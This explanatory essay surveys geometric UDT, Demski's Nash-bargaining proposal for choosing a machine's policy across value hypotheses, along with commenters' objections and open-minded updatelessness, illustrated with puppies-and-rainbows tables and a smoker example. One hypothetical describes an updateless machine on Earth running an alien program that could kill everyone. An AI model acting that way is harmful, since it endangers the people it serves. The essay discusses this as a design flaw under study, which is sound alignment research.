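Some opinions look nosy but only allow for an unreliable source. Suppose a machine tells someone that cows have feelings, and she concludes that eating them would have been wrong even if a glitch had made the machine say they had none. The cows have feelings in both cases, so she is only allowing for the machine's error. Her view would be nosy if she objected to people eating cows in a world where the correct values permitted it. That view sounds more eccentric, but many people would react similarly to a world whose inhabitants had decided that torture was good. When Demski proposed calling hypotheses without such concerns "nice neighbours", a commenter pointed out that such neighbours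 wouldn't mind if everyone around them was being tortured.

Some of the smoker's values may be nosy too. In the two-verdict example, the compromise was worth making only because each verdict covered both paths. The concern for all paths that made a single policy attractive can therefore also stop a machine from following the verdict she actually reaches.

If each hypothesis has one unit of weight and divides it equally between the worlds, every figure in the right-hand column of the table halves, and rainbows still come first. This gives little support to the earlier hope that nosiness would be limited because a hypothesis that puts some of its weight on other worlds has less left for its own.

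### A bargain between hypotheses

Demski objects to simply giving every nosy hypothesis a probability of zero, because human values may well be nosy, and if they are, the agent would have ruled out the correct hypothesis from the start. *Geometric UDT* instead proposes choosing the policy as if the hypotheses were parties negotiating a contract.

The proposal uses the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It needs a fallback, which is what happens if the parties can't agree. Write Sᵢ(π) for the score that policy π can expect by hypothesis i. The machine then chooses the policy that maximises the product of the gains over the fallback:

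[S₁(π) − S₁(fallback)] × [S₂(π) − S₂(fallback)] × …

The agent should consider only policies that give every hypothesis at least its fallback score. A commenter noticed that without this restriction, two losses of 10 would multiply to 100, the same result as two gains of 10.

Demski uses an updateful agent's policy as the fallback, so a hypothesis gains influence as evidence for it accumulates. Updateful agents can follow different policies. Suppose the evidence gives the puppy hypothesis a probability of 0.6. An agent that maximises expected value would make only puppies, since 0.6 × 90 = 54 is more than 0.4 × 100 = 40. An agent that uses Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acting on it, would make puppies six times in ten. The two methods lead to the same choice when the evidence is conclusive.

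We can now return to the case where both worlds count equally. The fallback is to make whatever people in each world value.

| Policy | Score by the rainbow hypothesis | Score by the puppy hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Make what people in that world value (fallback) | 100 | 90 |
| Make what people in that world don't value | 100 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 |

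Rainbows everywhere would gain 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and lose 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Dividing the space more finely doesn't help, because each hundredth of a universe switched from puppies to rainbows adds 1 to the rainbow score and subtracts 0.9 from the puppy score. No policy raises both scores, so the highest available product of the two gains is zero. The agent therefore keeps the fallback, which gives puppies to people who want puppies.

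People get what they love only because the machine keeps the updateful fallback when there is nothing to gain by departing from it. Under both hypotheses, making rainbows for people who love puppies and puppies for people who love rainbows is exactly as good as giving each group what it loves. The bargain protects each hypothesis's total score, and the fallback connects the machine's conduct to the people around it.

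If a policy can't be improved for one hypothesis without making it worse for another, it also maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. Demski therefore counts his proposal as a form of UDT, but one that uses a "fair" prior instead of the honest one. In this example, the honest prior is one half each, while the fair prior is 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies. Since 9/19 × 100 equals 10/19 × 90, the fair prior gives neither filling an advantage. It is meant to stop a machine from completely ignoring the true hypothesis despite overwhelming evidence for it, which may happen with the honest prior.

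### When trade pays

So far, the bargain has only supported the updateful policy, but it can also lead to a better one. Suppose each world is badly suited to producing what its people value. The rainbow world can yield 50 units of rainbows or 200 of puppies, and the puppy world can yield 50 units of puppies or 200 of rainbows. Both hypotheses again give the two worlds equal weight.

| Policy | Score by the rainbow hypothesis | Score by the puppy hypothesis |
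|---|---|---|
| Each world makes its own good (fallback) | 50 | 50 |
| Each world makes the other's good | 200 | 200 |
| Always make rainbows | 250 | 0 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 250 |

If each world makes the other's good, both scores rise from 50 to 200, and the product of the gains is 150 × 150 = 22,500. Rainbows everywhere would leave the puppy hypothesis below its fallback. The machine therefore makes the trade, which an updateful machine would not make because it acts on what it has learned about its own world. This is the same deal as the one with lollipops and paperclips, but with a guarantee that neither side loses by it.

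Ordinary UDT would make the trade too if the odds were even, since the trade has an expected value of 200, compared with 125 for rainbows everywhere. But if rainbows had a prior probability of 0.9, rainbows everywhere would be worth 0.9 × 250 = 225, and ordinary UDT would abandon the puppies, while geometric UDT would still trade.

The bargain's terms do depend on how the hypotheses are listed. Suppose the list has five almost identical versions of the rainbow hypothesis and one of the puppy hypothesis. The product then counts the rainbow gain five times, and the best policy shifts to scores of about 206 for rainbows and 175 for puppies. Demski mentions an alternative that adjusts each hypothesis's weight by its probability. The usual way is to raise each gain to the power of that probability, so that five versions at 0.1 each count the same as one at 0.5. But this also makes the bargain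 less equal when the probabilities are uneven. With rainbows at 0.9 and puppies at 0.1, the scores become 218.75 and 125, both still far above 50.

A commenter worried that this weighting would favour improbable hypotheses whenever the gains were smaller than 1. That worry seems mistaken when the probabilities are used as exponents. Measuring every gain in smaller units then multiplies the whole product by the same constant, so the same policy still scores highest.

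More troublingly, the trade has the machine make 200 units of rainbows and no puppies in the world where people value puppies. This is supposed to satisfy its makers, because their values give full weight to the 200 units of puppies it would have made if they had been different people. If they do feel that way, the trade is excellent for them, but if their values were wrongly described as nosy, they get 0 where an updateful machine would have given them 50. The guarantee that nobody does worse than the fallback applies to the hypotheses as written down, so it protects people only if one of those hypotheses correctly describes how far their concern extends beyond their own world.

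The smoker could be in the same position. Suppose the machine's policy is to give her cigarettes after she chooses health, in exchange for keeping her healthy on the path where she chooses pleasure. She would have good reason to ask whether she ever cared about that other path as much as the policy implies.

### Whether rainbows were the right answer

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought the problem it solves isn't real. The commenter argued that if it really doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world things happen in, there is no point in finding out which world this is, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources.

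Demski replied that the even odds could mean two things. If the odds describe what people want, so that people care equally about rainbows and puppies, then rainbows everywhere is right. If they describe people's uncertainty about true values that they can't yet state, then the best outcome is whatever satisfies those true values. He compared his argument to a style of statistics that looks for methods whose guarantees hold whatever the true figure is. The commenter answered that the second reading makes no difference once both hypotheses are nosy. Demski seemed to grant that the expected-value argument for tying a machine's values to ours depends on our values not being nosy. But he maintained that people shouldn't always follow their explicit estimate of expected value, because they may know that another option is better by their true values, whatever those are.

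Geometric UDT is never worse than the updateful fallback by any of the hypotheses, but it can be worse than making rainbows everywhere. If people's true values are nosy and in favour of rainbows, rainbows everywhere scores 200 and the bargain scores 100. The bargain is a form of insurance: it raises the worst score from 0 to 90 but lowers the average from 100 to 95. Most people would probably want that insurance when the whole universe is at stake, but that preference comes from their attitude to risk, not from the arithmetic.

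Another commenter suspected that the machine seems to have gone wrong because the example leaves out the process people want to follow. On this view, people want a good process that they trust to tell them whether the right answer is puppies or rainbows, rather than to hold a probability distribution over the answers and wait for the result. A properly built machine would follow that process too. This fits the smoker, who would like to think the matter through and act on what she concludes. But it also makes the process part of what she values, so it is again difficult to say which process, and in which order.

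### Making the goal local

A third commenter suggested what he called a cheap fix. Perhaps the mistake is telling the machine to maximise, everywhere, whatever pattern of values it will find in people. It could instead be told to make its conduct match the pattern it actually observes. A machine in the puppy world would then gain nothing from rainbows, whatever it might have observed elsewhere.

This amounts to using the left-hand column of the first table, where learning works and the score is 95. That may well be enough for an assistant with limited tasks. But it gives up the trade that raises both scores from 50 to 200, and if people care about other worlds, it leaves out part of what they care about.

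Making a goal local is also harder than it sounds. Suppose a machine should promote the welfare of creatures in the world it comes from, and it chooses its policy before it knows which world that is. An alien planet has a million times as many of these machines as Earth. The aliens will provide a modest utopia, worth 1, if the machines' policy is to run a certain program. On Earth, running it would forfeit a utopia worth 10 and might kill everyone. A policy of running the program has an expected value of almost 1, compared with about 0.00001 for refusing, so the machine on Earth runs it.

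One response is to let the machine update on observations that clarify what its goal means, and keep it updateless about everything else. When it learns that "the world I come from" means Earth, it stops counting the aliens. An objector then imagined a predictor who puts $1,000 in a transparent box and $10 in another, but only if he expects the machine to leave the $10 behind. On seeing the $1,000, the machine could decide that its goal refers to an Earth where both boxes contain money, and take both. The predictor would foresee this and leave both boxes empty. So the designer needs a rule for telling which observations clarify the goal and which only provide facts about the world. The smoker's afternoon on the ward changed both her beliefs and her values, and no obvious rule would classify it.

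### Exactly opposed hypotheses

Demski himself raises the most damaging objection to the bargain. If whatever is good by one hypothesis is equally bad by another, no policy can raise both scores. At least one of the gains is then always zero or negative, and the product of the gains can never rise above zero.

Suppose the trade that lifts rainbows and puppies from 50 to 200 leaves every building as it is, and we add one hypothesis that people want tall buildings and another that they want them gone. The gains are then 150, 150, 0 and 0, and their product is 0. The formula therefore ranks the trade no higher than the fallback, although it is worse under none of the hypotheses. Weighting the hypotheses by probability makes no difference, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so even a pair with one chance in a million would block the trade.

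It seems the machine could avoid this particular failure by setting aside any hypothesis whose score cannot rise, checking that its score doesn't fall, and maximising the product of the remaining gains. This repair fails if the list also contains the exact opposites of the rainbow and puppy hypotheses, because the trade then lowers two scores by 150 each. If every hypothesis has its opposite on the list, no option can raise one score without lowering another, so the machine is left with the fallback.

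Demski expects machine-learning methods to produce such a list often, because they start from very broad sets of hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal of signs gives another reason to expect one. A machine that inferred the smoker's preferences from her purchases, favoring simple explanations, would give nearly as much weight to the hypothesis that she hates whatever she seems to love as to the hypothesis that she loves it. Ordinary UDT does no better here. If the weights are equal, each pair of hypotheses cancels and every policy has the same expected value.

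Demski suggests that the policy might only have to be good for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the true human values. That would work if someone could choose such a coalition, but leaving out the minimiser while keeping the tempted smoker requires a normative assumption.

### Admitting possibilities one had not thought of

Geometric UDT makes precise an older idea that Macé, Clifton and Kollin developed in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) for agents that have overlooked something. They distinguish being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. An agent can commit to a policy and then discover a possibility that would have changed the commitment.

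Their example is a game of chicken. Alice drives towards someone who can predict what she will do. If he dares (keeps driving straight) and she swerves, she scores −1. If both dare, they crash and she scores −10. She commits to daring because she expects a driver who predicts this to swerve, which would give her 0. But he dares anyway, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers might be crazy and dare no matter what she does.

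If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the thought and keeps to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability p she would have given to crazy drivers at the start if she had thought of them. From that standpoint, always daring is worth −10p and swerving when he dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if p is more than one in ten. She is still updateless in one respect, because she doesn't raise p when this driver dares. She only corrects the list of possibilities her plan was based on.

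An open-minded agent can be exploited. If a sane driver knows that Alice will think of crazy drivers when she sees him dare, he can dare for that reason, and she will swerve. Macé and colleagues show that no agent whose awareness can grow can always both follow the policy that looks best from the corrected starting point and avoid this sort of exploitation. They prefer to accept the exploitation.

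Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) extends the argument from unawareness to learning in general. In one example, Omega comes back every week to ask for $100, citing the same coin toss each time, and a player who follows UDT pays forever. In another, the player's prior gives a 50% chance to a world run by lizards who richly reward people for being updateful, so she refuses to pay Omega on Earth. The lizards play the same role as No-mega. Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn anything, but that a broad prior contains many such worlds.

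He considers letting the standpoint move forward with time. For instance, an agent might always reason from what it knew a year ago. It would pay Omega $5,200 over a year and then stop. He doesn't claim that rationality requires this. He also reports a suggestion by Diffractor and the researcher Scott Garrabrant that different branches of possibility might bargain with one another. *Geometric UDT* turned this idea into a formula.

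In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one reader noted that worlds rewarding an act may cancel out against worlds punishing it, and Demski conceded that he had overstated how often the lizards would matter. Another reader argued that no agent can tell in advance which updates are safe. An agent that updates loses the advantages of commitment, while one that doesn't is stuck with its first opinions forever. Demski answered that an agent facing many similar decisions can be updateless in some and updateful in others. The second reader agreed, but insisted that the agent must still choose between the two in each decision. That objection is hard to dismiss for the smoker, who has only one life to plan.

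Another reader did not see why learning was a problem. If one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which, the reader argued, an updateless machine will do the calculation and open the right one. Demski replied in the same discussion with an early version of the puppies and rainbows example, arguing that a hypothesis about the envelopes matters only in worlds where it is true, while a hypothesis about values may also matter in worlds where it is false.

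Demski's 2024 essay also noted that nobody had proved that UDT "tiles", meaning that an agent using it would choose to keep using it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. The objection about opposed hypotheses appears to be unanswered, since *Geometric UDT* is the most recent post listed on LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026.

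Macé and colleagues left open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. A co-author explained in the later discussion that they had meant agents to revise a prior by becoming aware of new possibilities or by reflecting on how to set priors. The smoker similarly learns of a new option when a nurse on the ward mentions that former patients now meet for an evening walk. On Sunday she had planned only for smoking, quitting, and smoking on Fridays, and had never thought of keeping the company without the cigarettes. An open-minded plan lets her ask what she would have decided on Sunday if she had known of the walks. It also lets a tobacco company choose when some new pleasure first occurs to her, as the sane driver does with Alice.
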